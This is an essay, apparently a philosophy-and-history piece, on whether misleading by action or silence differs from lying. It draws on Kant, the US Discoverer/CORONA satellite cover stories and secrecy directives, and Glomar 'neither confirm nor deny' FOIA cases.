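Suppose three people each pack a trunk in full view of their neighbours, without saying anything. The bluffer is going nowhere but wants his neighbours to think he will be away. The traveller is leaving and doesn't want anyone to know where he is going. The storer is putting her winter clothes in the attic and realises the neighbours will think she is going on holiday.

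The traveller's neighbours correctly believe that he is leaving but don't know where he is going. He is only being reticent, and *Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006), which draws on Kant's ethical works and his letters to von Herbert, argues that this kind of reticence may be permissible. He would lose this defence if he strapped skis to his trunk before sailing for Egypt, because he would then be bluffing about his destination, though not about his departure.

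The storer is harder to classify, because her neighbours see the same thing as the bluffer's and form the same false belief. She has misled them, but she foresees their mistake without intending it. Her packing would have achieved everything she wanted even if no neighbour had seen it, whereas the bluffer's would have failed.

A possible test, then, is whether the person would still pack if nobody could see. The traveller and the person storing things would, but the bluffer would not.

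A person can fail the test innocently, since people do many harmless things only because someone is watching, such as waving to a friend. Someone who draws the curtains because a stranger is staring in may only want to keep the stranger from seeing his living room. When somebody fails the test, we therefore also need to ask what he wants the observer to conclude. The bluffer wants the observer to believe something false, unlike the man who waves.

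The result also depends on which decision one tests. The storer would pack her winter clothes anyway, but if she drags the trunk to the front window and folds them there for an hour, she may be doing that for the neighbours. Kant writes that Law "went on building". Law may have started because he wanted the buildings and continued because he wanted to look settled, in which case he would pass the test only for the decision to start. Governments often have mixed motives of this kind, as with the biomedical flights that lent support to the stated purpose of early American satellites.

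Someone who passes the test may still have a duty to speak. Suppose the storer rents her rooms, and her landlady sees the trunk and starts showing the rooms to new tenants. The storer didn't pack in order to deceive anyone, but she can now see that the landlady is about to make a costly mistake. She could prevent it with a sentence, and she ought to. If she keeps quiet because the confusion suits her, her silence has a purpose that her packing didn't. Chisholm and Feehan would say that she is now deceiving the landlady by omission. Under Mahon's strictest definition she probably isn't, since she didn't produce the evidence in order to mislead.

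### Whether misleading is better than lying

Philosophers disagree about whether the bluffer behaves any better by packing a trunk than he would by telling his neighbours, "I'm off to Vienna tomorrow."

MacIntyre traces the disagreement to two moral traditions. In one, a lie is mainly an offence against trust, so it generally makes no difference whether someone deceives with a false statement or in some other way. In the other, a lie is mainly an offence against truth, and no lie is ever justified, although some deceptions may be. People in the second tradition admire St Athanasius, whose persecutors were chasing him up the Nile when they met him coming down it, failed to recognise him and asked whether Athanasius was close at hand. He replied, "He is not far from here," and they hurried on. MacIntyre places Kant in the second tradition and reads him as holding that people are, at least in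 some cases, responsible for the mistaken inferences they draw from what someone else says or does.

*You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)* (Huete Rodríguez, 2023) reviews the modern forms of this idea. Jonathan Adler noted that it rests on treating each person as a rational, autonomous being who is responsible for the inferences he draws. Jennifer Saul replied by comparing two mugging victims, one who is always careful and one who wanders through dangerous areas at night with money hanging out of his pocket. The careless victim may bear some responsibility, but his mugger is no less guilty than the careful victim's. To answer the objection that both crimes are muggings, whereas lying and misleading are different acts, Huete Rodríguez adds a poisoner who can either hand her victim a poisoned cup of tea or give him an empty cup and leave a poisoned pot within reach. She is equally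 to blame if he pours the tea himself.

Saul seems to be right about this, and the luggage strengthens her point. A sharp listener might have noticed that Athanasius's answer was oddly vague and asked him his name, but the bluffer gives his neighbours no such clue. A man packing a trunk is good evidence that he is going away, and they have reasoned correctly from it. If responsibility for a false belief falls on those who reasoned carelessly, none of it falls on them. The best defence of the bluffer is that his neighbours had no business looking. Kant thought that nobody has a right to spy on his neighbours, and people who peer through windows perhaps take what they see at their own risk. But this defence fails if the man packs in his front garden, because he has then invited everyone to look.

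Adler's second argument was that people sometimes have a legitimate need to deceive, for example to protect their privacy or to be tactful, so it is useful to have a norm that demands more truthfulness in what we say than in what we otherwise convey. Saul answered that if the need justifies the deception, the norm should depend on the need and not on the method. We can compare these views using the lamp that many people leave on a timer when they go away, so that burglars will think someone is at home. Hardly anyone objects to this, although it is meant to deceive. If it would be just as acceptable to shout "There are three of us in here!" at a man forcing the back door, the burglar's intentions justify both tricks, and it doesn't matter that the lamp involves no words. Anyone who accepts the lamp but not the shout agrees with the position Kant took in 1797.

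Other defenders of the distinction appeal to trust. Alan Strudler argued that a speaker who asserts something asks for more trust than one who merely implies it, and so betrays more if it is false. Jonathan Webber added that a person caught implying something false loses credibility only in what he implies, so others can still ask him directly. The neighbours could likewise ask the bluffer whether he is really going away. Huete Rodríguez doubts that people make such fine distinctions, since they may conclude that he is dishonest and stop trusting anything he says. Sam Berstler defended the distinction differently, arguing that liars exploit the conventions that give words their meaning without keeping to them. This seems right about liars, and it would clear the bluffer completely, because he uses no words. But as Emanuel Viebahn objected, the choice between lying and misleading seems to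 matter more to the person addressed than to other speakers of the language. The neighbours' complaint is that the bluffer fooled them, which Berstler's argument doesn't address.

Kant used the distinction himself. In 1794 King Friedrich Wilhelm II ordered him to stop disparaging Christianity. Kant promised, "as your Majesty's faithful subject", to give up all public lectures and papers on religion. After the king died in 1797, Kant returned to the subject and explained that he had chosen the phrase so that the promise would lapse with the king's death. MacIntyre regards this as misleading the censors without lying to them. Sorensen and Proops, in *Kant and the King*, think it was a lie. In their view the phrase did not limit the promise, just as someone who guarantees "as your devoted fan" that a set of guitar strings will not break is still bound by the guarantee when he stops being a fan.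 Even if they are wrong about the phrase, the pledge is harder to defend than the luggage, because Kant had given the king an answer. According to his lectures, a person may equivocate to put off someone who is trying to extort the truth, but equivocation belongs with lying when the speaker lets it be understood that he is expressing his real thoughts. Kant could plead that the king was threatening him, but he could hardly deny having made a declaration.

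Bacin gives Kant a better defence of the distinction. On his reading, Kant thinks lying is worse than misleading because a liar misrepresents his own mind while presenting himself as truthful, and so violates a duty to himself, not because lying does more harm to the listener or because speech is sacred. Violating this duty would make lying a different kind of wrong from misleading. But misleading would not therefore be innocent, and the defence has little to do with the people who have been fooled.

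Kant's lectures also contain an argument that counts against the bluffer. Kant condemns spreading false news, even when it injures nobody in particular, because people can learn about the world only from their own experience and from what others tell them. If everyone spread false news, nobody could learn anything from others. Similarly, if everyone staged false appearances, people could no longer trust their own experience of one another and would have to suspect that any packed trunk was a trick. Kant doesn't extend his argument to staged appearances, but it is hard to see how he could avoid doing so.

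J. G. Fichte, Kant's younger contemporary, seems to go too far in the other direction by counting every intentional deception as a lie. According to Sorensen and Proops, he included wordless acts meant to mislead, and even a failure to correct an error one did not cause. By this standard the bluffer is a liar, and so is the storer if she lets her neighbours go on thinking she is on holiday. It seems more accurate to say that a lie betrays a trust the speaker has asked for, which the bluffer does not do, and that deliberately giving people a false belief needs a justification whether or not it involves a lie.

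The bluffer can't supply that justification by pointing out that he never said anything. If the neighbours ask the traveller where he is going, he can tell them it is none of their business, and that is a complete answer because he has only withheld information. The bluffer can say the same about his plans, but that doesn't answer the neighbours' complaint that he packed the trunk to mislead them.

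## American military satellites, 1958–1966: from a false purpose to none

In 1958 the United States government was about to launch satellites to photograph the Soviet Union. It prepared a cover story that gave the launches a false purpose, and scheduled real animal flights to make the story believable. Like Kant's man with the luggage, it arranged for onlookers to draw a false conclusion. Four years later it stopped giving a purpose for any particular military launch. The officials who made this change wrote down many of their reasons, and the government has since declassified the papers.

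The Air Force had wanted a reconnaissance satellite since 1955. Its project, WS-117L, was to develop film in orbit, scan it and radio the pictures down. Perry's official history, *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program, 1960-1965*, describes a quarrel over whether to admit this. The commanders of the Strategic Air Command and many other senior officers wanted the country to spy from space openly. Others, including Richard Bissell of the CIA, wanted to do it secretly. People in their camp feared that President Eisenhower's campaign to reserve space for "peaceful purposes" would lead him to forbid it. In early 1958 Eisenhower approved a secret programme, CORONA, which would drop its exposed film back to earth in a capsule.

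### The Discoverer story

Officials first planned to hide CORONA inside WS-117L. By September 1958 they had decided against it, because everyone knew WS-117L was for reconnaissance and nervous superiors might cancel anything connected with it. They set out a replacement in a cover plan of 8 December 1958, later released by the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that has managed American spy satellites since 1961.

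Too many people knew about WS-117L for anyone to deny that the country was building a spy satellite, so the planners divided the project in two. The part that used Atlas rockets, called SENTRY and later SAMOS, remained an acknowledged reconnaissance programme. The part that used Thor rockets became Discoverer, officially a series of engineering experiments unrelated to reconnaissance. Anyone looking for an American spy satellite would find SAMOS and might stop looking.

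The planners also considered telling the press nothing. They thought silence would invite Soviet spies to look harder and would "create an air of mystery and encourage damaging speculation". Outsiders could easily watch launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, and the capsules needed large recovery crews. Anyone who saw this activity and heard no explanation would try to come up with one. Joseph and Malis (2026) describe a similar problem in the American operation that ousted Guatemala's president in 1954. When people see a result that their government wanted, but no public action that could explain it, they infer that the government acted covertly. A cover story gives them another explanation.

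Different audiences could see different things, so the planners prepared a different explanation for each.

- Reporters would get short announcements and could attend some of the harmless launches. The planners hoped that this would make them more willing to stay away from the rest, and that in time it would "exhaust" Vandenberg as a news story.
- Press releases would emphasise hardware and say little about scientific data, because scientists might claim a right to see the data.
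- Military and company staff who might guess the truth would get fuller technical explanations, some of them classified so as to seem more credible.
- Lockheed, which built the spacecraft, did the secret work in a separate department that had at first posed as part of a helicopter company. This department would ask colleagues elsewhere in the firm for data on ten subjects, some real and some fictitious, so that they would guess wrongly what it was building. The planners called these requests "leaks". One released copy of the plan has the passage blacked out, but it is legible in another that the National Reconnaissance Office released.

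Much of what the planners proposed to say was true. CORONA did need new guidance and recovery techniques, and they noted that press releases could describe the launches as experiments to develop them. But they also wanted to say that the vehicles were designed "exclusively" to advance unmanned space flight, which would have been a lie. They proposed to explain the polar orbit by the safety rules at Vandenberg, where a rocket fired eastwards would have passed over populated land. The passage over the Soviet Union would then seem what they called "coincidental". The explanation was a half-truth, because the rules were real but a spy satellite needed that orbit anyway.

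The planners set aside five vehicles, including two spares, for biomedical flights that would serve as evidence for the cover story. Mice were to fly on the third and fourth launches and a primate on the seventh. NASA agreed to say that the flights were useful for sending people into space, and perhaps they were. The case is mixed by the test of whether someone would still act if nobody could see, because the government had its own reasons to learn how animals fare in orbit but also wanted outsiders to see these animals and draw a false conclusion about the other flights. The planners were more candid about two further payloads, for navigation and for early warning of attack, which the Defense Department's research agency was to develop "to further support the cover plan".

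If someone saw a camera, officials would fall back on a second story. They could say the camera was there to observe the stars, or to keep a continuous record of the horizon during stabilisation tests. If people asked why the public had not heard about the cameras, officials would say that national security had prevented disclosure. That refusal to explain would itself have protected a lie, because it would have suggested that the secret was an astronomical one.

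In August 1960 a CORONA capsule brought back film for the first time. According to Richelson's *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (2007), the film held more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 spy plane flights had produced. Weeks later, an official updated the cover stories in *Primary and Secondary Cover Stories for the DISCOVERER (Satellite) Program* (1960), another paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office. He listed a purpose for every launch up to the twenty-third. The fifteenth, for example, would be described as a study of a real stabilisation problem on the fourteenth. If the Soviets got hold of a camera, officials would say that Discoverer had been testing parts for SAMOS, including a camera flown for the first time to see how the sun affected it. That October, at a meeting about SAMOS, someone suggested reporting successful flights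 as failures.

### How the story wore out

A false purpose has to stay consistent with what people see. An engineering programme should solve its problems, publish its results and end. According to Siddiqi and Day, in *Lies, damned lies, and cover stories*, the original plan was for about a dozen CORONA flights, but the launches continued because the Air Force failed to produce a successor. Few papers or data appeared, and eventually nobody believed that the country needed dozens of engineering tests. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, officials had already questioned, in a top-secret report of 17 March 1959, whether Discoverer could go on hiding CORONA if flights continued into 1960.

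The U-2's cover story had meanwhile collapsed. The American government had claimed since 1956 that the plane did weather research. When the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960, American officials said a NASA weather plane had strayed off course, and the CIA painted another U-2 in NASA colours to show reporters. The Soviet government then produced the wreckage and the pilot. Siddiqi and Day point out that NASA's officials were angry and that, as far as is known, the agency never again provided cover for an intelligence programme. A government that gives a false purpose gives its opponents a statement to disprove, a risk it avoids by keeping quiet.

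After the U-2 affair the Air Force stopped talking freely about SAMOS. Rules issued on 17 January 1961, three days before President Kennedy took office, let officials announce a SAMOS launch and whether the satellite had reached orbit, but not how it performed there. Reporting on the second SAMOS launch two weeks later, Time called the secrecy the most significant thing about the flight. It also called the secrecy "academic", because the Air Force had openly described SAMOS as a "spy in the sky" less than a year earlier, and a general had explained the principles to a House committee in 1958. By going quiet after saying so much, the Air Force had drawn attention to the programme without hiding anything important.

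### From one silence to all of them

One solution was to classify every military space project, even the purely scientific ones. A government historian compared the idea to the saying that "at night all cats are gray". Siddiqi and Day trace it to Joseph Charyk, the Under Secretary of the Air Force, and Colonel John Martin, who in the summer of 1960 wanted to develop a high-resolution satellite called GAMBIT without revealing that it existed.

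A National Reconnaissance Office briefing that runs to May 1966 records how this idea became policy. In March 1961 the Kennedy administration asked for a plan to protect reconnaissance from space, because it was worried about how the Soviet Union would react. RAINCOAT, dated 3 April 1961, proposed to control information about all military space activity "to provide cover for reconnaissance programs". Arbitrary numbers would replace the programmes' nicknames, nobody would link a launch to a mission, and a single office would enforce the rules. The Air Force began to apply the plan within weeks, but in July the Pentagon's head of public affairs complained that extra details were still getting into the press.

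UMBRELLA, a more limited plan, followed on 14 September. After a launch, officials would say only whether the satellite had reached orbit. They would release nothing about payloads or recoveries, and the budget would combine all payloads in one classified line. They could still hold press conferences on non-reconnaissance missions some days after launch.

Discoverer didn't yet fit this scheme. Siddiqi and Day write that officials gave up the cover story with the twenty-ninth launch, but the government seems to have kept announcing Discoverer flights for some time after that. On 8 March 1962 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was still worried about announcements of the satellites' launch and retrieval, and asked, "Can't we hide these activities completely?" Charyk's office answered that abruptly changing the practice for a single programme would be difficult, and that any new policy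 should cover the entire military space programme. If only the Discoverer announcements had stopped, people would have wondered why.

On 23 March 1962 the Pentagon issued Directive S-5200.13, which classified the details of every military space programme. It explained that protecting some programmes while launching others openly would "emphasize sensitive projects". The planners of 1958 had a similar worry about CORONA, so they gave it a false purpose. The Pentagon now withheld the purpose of harmless programmes as well as secret ones.

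The National Reconnaissance Office's briefing summarised what officials could and could not announce under the directive, "constructively interpreted".

| When | Officials could announce | They could not announce |
|---|---|---|
| Long before a launch | A programme's broad objectives | The launch date, a launch schedule, or a nickname for the programme |
| Just after a launch | The combination of rocket and space vehicle | The payload, or the programme it belonged to |
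| Later | Results, credited to a programme | Which flight had produced them |

Visitors without a security clearance could no longer attend launches either. But the rules still let a team that had built a scientific satellite explain its aims beforehand and publish its findings afterwards, as long as nobody could match either to a particular rocket. Officials therefore withheld the link between a launch and its purpose more than they withheld purposes in general.

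### A policy without denials

This left open what the government should say about reconnaissance itself. In May 1962 Kennedy asked for a policy that would protect the satellites during negotiations over the peaceful uses of space. An interdepartmental committee proposed one, and Kennedy approved it on 10 July as NSC Action 2454. The National Security Council (1962) recorded three decisions about purposes.

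1. The government would go on refusing to identify individual military launches by mission.
2. It would speak more openly, though in no more detail, about the military space programme as a whole. It would give the programme a public nickname, state its objectives "in broad and general terms" and describe every military launch in those terms.
3. It would not for the time being run a "truly clandestine" programme, which the Council defined as one with covert, unregistered launches and a public denial that the country was engaged in reconnaissance. It would only develop the ability to run one in case it ever became necessary.

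The third decision is the clearest break with Discoverer, whose planners had wanted people to accept an explanation that "denies any connection" with reconnaissance. Officials now had to say "observation" or "photographic" instead of "reconnaissance" where they could, but they were not to disclaim all interest in reconnaissance. If the Soviet Union pressed for a ban, they were to defend the principle in public. The Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy's *Report on Political and Informational Aspects of Satellite Reconnaissance Policy* listed among its aims avoiding statements that others could later use as evidence of American "duplicity", which committee members had good reason to worry about two years after the U-2 affair.

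If the general description had mentioned only communications and navigation, it would have been a half-truth. "Observation" is vague, but it does include photographing the Soviet Union, so someone who heard it was less likely to form a false belief. The Council also wanted officials to study whether they should sometimes call the weather satellites Tiros and Nimbus "photographic", to help people get used to photography from space. The aim was to win acceptance for spy satellites by associating them with harmless ones. This wording was calculated, but it was not obviously deceptive, because Tiros and Nimbus did take photographs.

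Under the policy, American officials were still to brief certain allies and neutral countries about the programme, but only orally and in a way that gave the Communist states no "usable evidence" that the United States had officially acknowledged it.

### How well the silence worked

Charyk, by then director of the National Reconnaissance Office, called the directive "gratifyingly successful" in February 1963. Newspapers gave military launches a formulaic paragraph or two. He hadn't seen even a local story about a capsule recovery for months, and "spy in the sky" stories were much less popular than six to twelve months earlier. The planners of 1958 had feared an air of mystery, but after a year of silence about everything, reporters seemed mostly uninterested.

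Charyk wasn't an impartial judge, because he had helped invent the policy. Reporters might also have lost interest without it, since rocket launches were becoming routine. GAMBIT is better evidence. According to Siddiqi and Day, details of several other reconnaissance projects leaked to the press, often to the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, but GAMBIT's did not, and outsiders didn't learn the spacecraft's true nature for decades. They add that newspaper coverage is a poor guide to what the KGB knew. Anyone who could track a satellite could see that it was in a polar orbit and guess that it carried a camera, but the quality of the camera remained hidden.

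The directive could do little to hide what people already knew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Our Space Policy Evolved* (1962), published nine days after the directive, named SAMOS among the projects that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might want abolished. It also mentioned a reconnaissance satellite system that the Air Force had been studying and developing for ten years.

Uniform silence also burdens people whose work doesn't need it. The National Reconnaissance Office's briefing lists their complaints under the heading "exemption syndrome". Programme managers said that their payloads weren't sensitive, that other agencies did similar work openly, that secrecy made their projects costlier and harder to manage, or that too many people already knew. The office replied that the rules hadn't slowed technical progress or cost significantly more, that scientists could still publish,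 and that Congress had been most generous to the "blackest" programmes. Siddiqi and Day are less sure about the cost, since staff on every project needed security clearances and nobody knows how much the restrictions added to the bill. People who had to keep obviously harmless secrets also came to feel some contempt for secrecy.

Each complaint was reasonable by itself, but every exemption left fewer harmless launches for the secret ones to hide among. In March 1966 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered open launches for the rest of the year at the Titan IIIC complex at Cape Kennedy, where the payloads included communications satellites and the VELA satellites for detecting nuclear tests. A memorandum on these launches, released by the National Reconnaissance Office, also excepts the Manned Orbiting Laboratory. In May an official in the Pentagon's research directorate proposed revisions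 that, according to the briefing, would in effect have abolished the directive. The briefing ended with the questions "What cover is now available?" and "How many launchings per year?" By the briefing's reasoning, a communications satellite with no announced purpose was useful because outsiders could not tell it from a spy satellite.

### The argument inside the government

The officials argued for secrecy even though they believed that the Soviet government already knew about the programme. The committee of 1962 wrote that there could be "little doubt" of this, and thought that the Soviets could make a reasonable estimate of the cameras' resolution from what they knew of the U-2's. It worried more that a public statement would make the Soviet leaders feel they had to react strongly to protect their prestige. American intelligence agencies had reasoned similarly in a *Special National Intelligence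 Estimate* published by the State Department. They thought that if the United States gave another explanation for its satellites, such as scientific research, the Soviets would more likely than not let the matter rest until they could destroy one or had convincing proof of its mission, such as an authoritative American acknowledgement. The committee thought that the Soviets might have some ability to attack satellites by 1963, so it didn't want to give them a reason to.

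On this argument, the government withheld the satellites' purpose from its own citizens so that the Soviet government would not have to respond to a public statement of it. The man in the garden similarly keeps quiet in front of the woman next door because a burglar might overhear, but the Soviet government already knew the purpose and preferred that nobody mention it.

Some insiders thought secrecy made the satellites more vulnerable. Richard Leghorn, whose company, Itek, built CORONA's camera, argued in April 1959 that secrecy made people see the satellites as espionage, the "worst possible" context politically. He wanted a political campaign to present them in a better light. In 1961 a State Department official proposed showing Soviet officials some American intelligence, including a CORONA photograph. The head of a CIA security branch replied that this would do "grievous damage", but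 his only argument was a list of the great lengths to which people had already gone to keep the secret. Richelson finds the CIA's reply circular.

The committee that recommended continued secrecy in 1962 also recorded its drawbacks. American negotiators couldn't explain to their allies why they opposed certain rules for outer space, so they risked isolation over minor-looking issues that, the committee wrote, "our enemies" understood better than "our friends". The secrecy also hindered intelligence work. In January 1962, a Defense Department official complained that the analysts who would interpret the pictures from a new CORONA camera couldn't prepare because they weren't allowed to learn about it. In 1964 Adrian Fisher, of the government's arms control agency, suggested making satellite photography legitimate through an international body that would store, and perhaps interpret, both countries'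 pictures. The CIA had reservations, and the officials who met to discuss the idea settled for publishing a study based on unclassified sources.

There was a strong case for keeping the details secret, because a country that knows what a camera can see, and when it will pass overhead, knows what to hide. The case for concealing that the reconnaissance satellites existed at all was weaker, and it weakened further with time. The Soviets protested against Discoverer from the start, even without an official American admission. They stopped in 1962, when they launched a reconnaissance satellite of their own, and by 1964 Khrushchev was publicly remarking on such satellites. An American admission might still have provoked a crisis, but by then there was little evidence that it would.

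Disclosing more wouldn't necessarily have been more honest. A memorandum of May 1967, probably by a CIA official, suggested admitting that American satellites could photograph objects 3 to 10 feet across, while implying that the country needed nothing better. The admission would have been true but would have helped to hide work on sharper cameras. In 1976 the director of the CIA, George Bush, asked President Ford to declassify the fact of satellite reconnaissance without announcing it. The government declassified it in 1978.

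### Who was misled

The Soviet government was also spying on the United States, so it had no claim to an explanation. The Discoverer planners hoped to give it a false one, and even considered a beacon that would broadcast meaningless code to confuse anyone listening. But the Soviets apparently suspected by 1960 that Discoverer was for reconnaissance, so the attempt to deceive them mostly failed. The cover story may still have been useful, since a government that only suspects something can choose to do nothing about it. After 1962, American officials assumed that the Soviets knew the satellites' general purpose, and withheld what each launch did and how well it worked. The Soviets still had years of tracking data to go on.

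Reporters fared worse under the first policy. Planners used reporters' good will by inviting them to harmless launches, partly so that they would leave the others alone. A reporter who printed the official purpose in 1959 passed on a falsehood to readers who trusted the newspaper more than they would have trusted a press officer. After 1962, reporters knew that the Pentagon wouldn't say what a rocket was for, and could write that. When the *Washington Post* published an article on reconnaissance from space in December 1963, the CIA's preliminary view was that it contained nothing new. Officials were no longer trying to make reporters believe something false, though they were very pleased when reporters lost interest.

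The American public had the strongest claim to know what the satellites were for, but was the least able to find out. Citizens paid for the satellites, and in the late 1950s they were voting amid a political dispute over whether the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. They couldn't track orbits, and few would have noticed that Discoverer produced hardly any scientific papers. The cover story therefore probably worked best on the people the government had least reason to deceive. If the government had told them nothing, they would have been uninformed, which could also have distorted their political judgement, but no official statement would have misled them.

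The change mattered even more for people inside the programmes. Under the cover plan, Lockheed employees received bogus requests for data from their own colleagues, and SAMOS engineers were told only that Discoverer was for "advanced engineering tests". In 1963, an engineer without a clearance could simply be told that he had no need to know.

### The story nobody took back

When the government stopped making the Discoverer announcements, it could have said that the earlier ones were false, but it did not. This complicates the favourable verdict on its later silence.

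The man digging a bomb shelter only let a rumour about a swimming pool stand, whereas the government had started the Discoverer story and arranged evidence for it. By Chisholm and Feehan's account, the government was still deceiving everyone who believed the story. This is less clear under Carson's broader definition, because some of these people would probably have kept believing it whatever officials did in 1963. Even so, someone who has told a lie normally has a duty to correct it, which a bystander to a rumour does not have. Secrecy may have justified delaying the correction, but the delay prolonged a deception as well as keeping a secret.

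The old story could also mislead people about new launches. CORONA continued after the Discoverer name disappeared, and officials now announced little more than the type of rocket. A newspaper reader who remembered Discoverer and read that another Thor had gone up from Vandenberg might reasonably have supposed, from what the government had said years earlier, that the engineering tests were still going on. The same announcement would have left a reader who had never heard of Discoverer uninformed about the launch's purpose, but not misled.

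It is hard to know how many people this affected. The story had lost credibility before officials dropped it, and the press had been writing about spy satellites since the 1950s. Officials could hardly have withdrawn the story without revealing CORONA, since anyone told that Discoverer had not been an engineering programme would have asked what it was. They might have reduced the damage by announcing in 1962 that people should not rely on any earlier description of a military satellite. That would have given people less reason to hold the false belief without confirming the true purpose, although reporters would certainly have asked which descriptions officials meant.

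In 1978 the United States admitted that it photographed other countries from space, but it didn't say which satellites it had used. Someone who had learned as a student that Discoverer was a series of engineering experiments could have accepted the admission and still believed that cover story.

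## Refusing to confirm or deny: the Glomar Explorer and nuclear-armed ships

The Pentagon could keep quiet about its launches partly because it chose when to speak. Someone who is asked a direct question doesn't have that choice, because silence is also a reply, and the person who asked will try to work out what it means.

Suppose the woman next door asks the man whether the hole is for a pool, then whether it is for a wine cellar, and he says no both times. When she asks whether it is for a bomb shelter, he says he'd rather not say. Nothing he said was false, but he has effectively told her that it is a bomb shelter, because she knows he would have said no if the answer were no. In the formula for elimination, the chance that a man without a shelter would refuse to answer is close to zero.

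He can prevent this only by refusing to answer, whatever the truth is. He has to decline the question about the shelter even when he is digging a pool, and he has to start before he has anything to hide, because a refusal will stand out if he freely explained his earlier holes.

The phrase "neither confirm nor deny" goes back to at least 1840, according to *neither confirm nor deny / Glomar response* (2025). In June 1878 the American Secretary of State, William Evarts, forbade his staff to answer yes or no when outsiders asked what the department had or had not done. The archivist David Langbart (2024) reproduces the order in *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer* but doesn't know what prompted it. The order would have been useless if it had covered only things the department had done, because staff could then have denied everything else, and a refusal to answer would have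 implied a yes.

### The ship and the request

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific about 1,500 miles from Hawaii, in some 16,000 feet of water. The Soviet Union failed to recover it. The CIA decided to raise it, and had an enormous ship built with help from the businessman Howard Hughes, as Unredacted's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2014) describes. Nobody could hide such a ship, so the CIA gave it a false purpose. Public listings called the Hughes Glomar Explorer a research vessel belonging to Hughes's Summa Corporation, and a government contract said that it would operate "under the guise of" a commercial deep-sea mining project. The attempt to raise the submarine succeeded only in part.

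The CIA persuaded the *New York Times* to hold back a story by Seymour Hersh, but in March 1975 several news organisations published what they knew. William Colby, the agency's director, advised the administration to say nothing. Unredacted (2012) recounts that the next day's *Los Angeles Times* carried the headline "Administration Won't Talk About Sub Raised by CIA." The newspaper treated the operation as a fact and the refusal to discuss it as news, so the silence evidently misled nobody there.

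The journalist Harriet Phillippi then used the Freedom of Information Act to request the CIA's records of its efforts to keep the story out of the press. The agency answered that, in the interest of national security, it could neither confirm nor deny the government's involvement, and that even the existence of such records was secret. Lawyers have called such an answer a Glomar response ever since.

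In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright explained that it was as if Phillippi had asked to see a document that read either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not", and the CIA had classified that document. Someone who asks for a secret letter already knows it exists, but Phillippi was asking about something whose existence was the alleged secret, so the CIA couldn't describe what it was withholding without answering her.

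This makes the reply very hard to check, because a judge has no documents to examine. The lower court had relied on two sealed statements that Phillippi's lawyers could not see. On appeal, Wright and one colleague reversed its decision. They required the CIA first to explain in public, in as much detail as possible, why it could not answer, and to let Phillippi test the explanation. The judge could look at secret evidence only after that. Phillippi had not argued that such refusals were always unlawful, and the appeals court did not say that they were. Unredacted wrongly reports that the appeals court upheld the CIA's position.

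The third judge, George MacKinnon, dissented. He thought the CIA could refuse the request without explanation because a statute exempted it from disclosing the "functions" of its personnel. Wright replied that on this reading the CIA would never have to disclose anything.

By then the government had weakened its position by admitting, in a Los Angeles tax case, that it owned the ship and by releasing the contract that mentioned the mining cover. It now argued, much as officials had about satellites, that official confirmation still differs in international affairs from rumour and speculation. Wright answered that the government could no longer avoid officially confirming its involvement with the ship. He also found it "less than self-evident" that admitting to records of talks with the press would reveal anything more about the project. The CIA's director had a duty to protect intelligence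 secrets in general, so evidence that he had telephoned editors would not necessarily show that his agency had sent the ship. After the case went back to the lower court, the new Carter administration gave up the refusal and acknowledged the CIA's role in May 1977, according to *Phillippi v. C.I.A*, a later D.C. Circuit decision in the same dispute.

The mining story was a deception, and it worked on people who had no reason to doubt a shipping list. When Phillippi, who had read the newspapers, asked the CIA a precise question, it told her openly that it would not answer. That reply was a different kind of act, because it left her no better informed but gave her no new false belief.

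### When officials have already spoken

Chief Judge Merrick Garland set out the modern conditions for refusing to confirm or deny in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013). An agency must normally say whether it has the requested records. It may refuse only if confirming or denying their existence would itself cause a harm that the Freedom of Information Act recognises. In national security cases, judges give substantial weight to the agency's sworn reasons and will accept them if they are logical or plausible. But the agency can no longer refuse once it has officially acknowledged the fact it wants to protect.

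In law, whether an agency has acknowledged something depends on who disclosed it, and hardly at all on what the public already believes. Leaks do not count as acknowledgement, a point the Office of Government Information Services (2024), part of the National Archives, makes about the Glomar Explorer itself. Press reports do not count either. The privacy group EPIC lost a similar case against the National Security Agency despite widespread news coverage of the matter it had asked about (EPIC, *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy*, 2013). A statement by an unrelated agency usually does not count as acknowledgement either.

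In Garland's case, the people whose statements counted had spoken. The American Civil Liberties Union had asked the CIA in January 2010 for records on the use of drones to kill particular people. The CIA replied that it could not say whether it had any, because the answer would show whether it was involved in drone strikes or at least had an "intelligence interest" in them. The request also covered drones flown by the armed forces, so a yes would have revealed only an intelligence interest, not that the CIA flew any drones itself.

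By 2013 President Obama had discussed drone strikes in an online interview, and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had confirmed them in a speech. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, had told an audience in 2009 that he could not go into particulars, but that the strikes were very precise and "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda's leaders. Garland thought it hard to believe that Panetta could give such assurances if the CIA had no documents on the subject. He declined to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

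The CIA's loss was limited, since it still did not have to say whether it flew drones. Garland also left open an even less detailed response, in which the agency would admit that it had some records without saying how many or listing them.

It is hard to name anyone the CIA's refusal deceived, since by then nobody could have doubted that the agency was interested in drones. The statements made around the refusal are more troubling. A CIA official had sworn that no authorised official had disclosed whether the agency had such an interest. That was an assertion, and a person can lie when explaining why she will not answer, even if the refusal itself is honest. Panetta, for his part, gave the public the flattering part of the story while his agency would not say whether it had any records that might have tested it. If such records showed something worse, his assurance was a half-truth, and the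 refusal helped keep the public from finding out.

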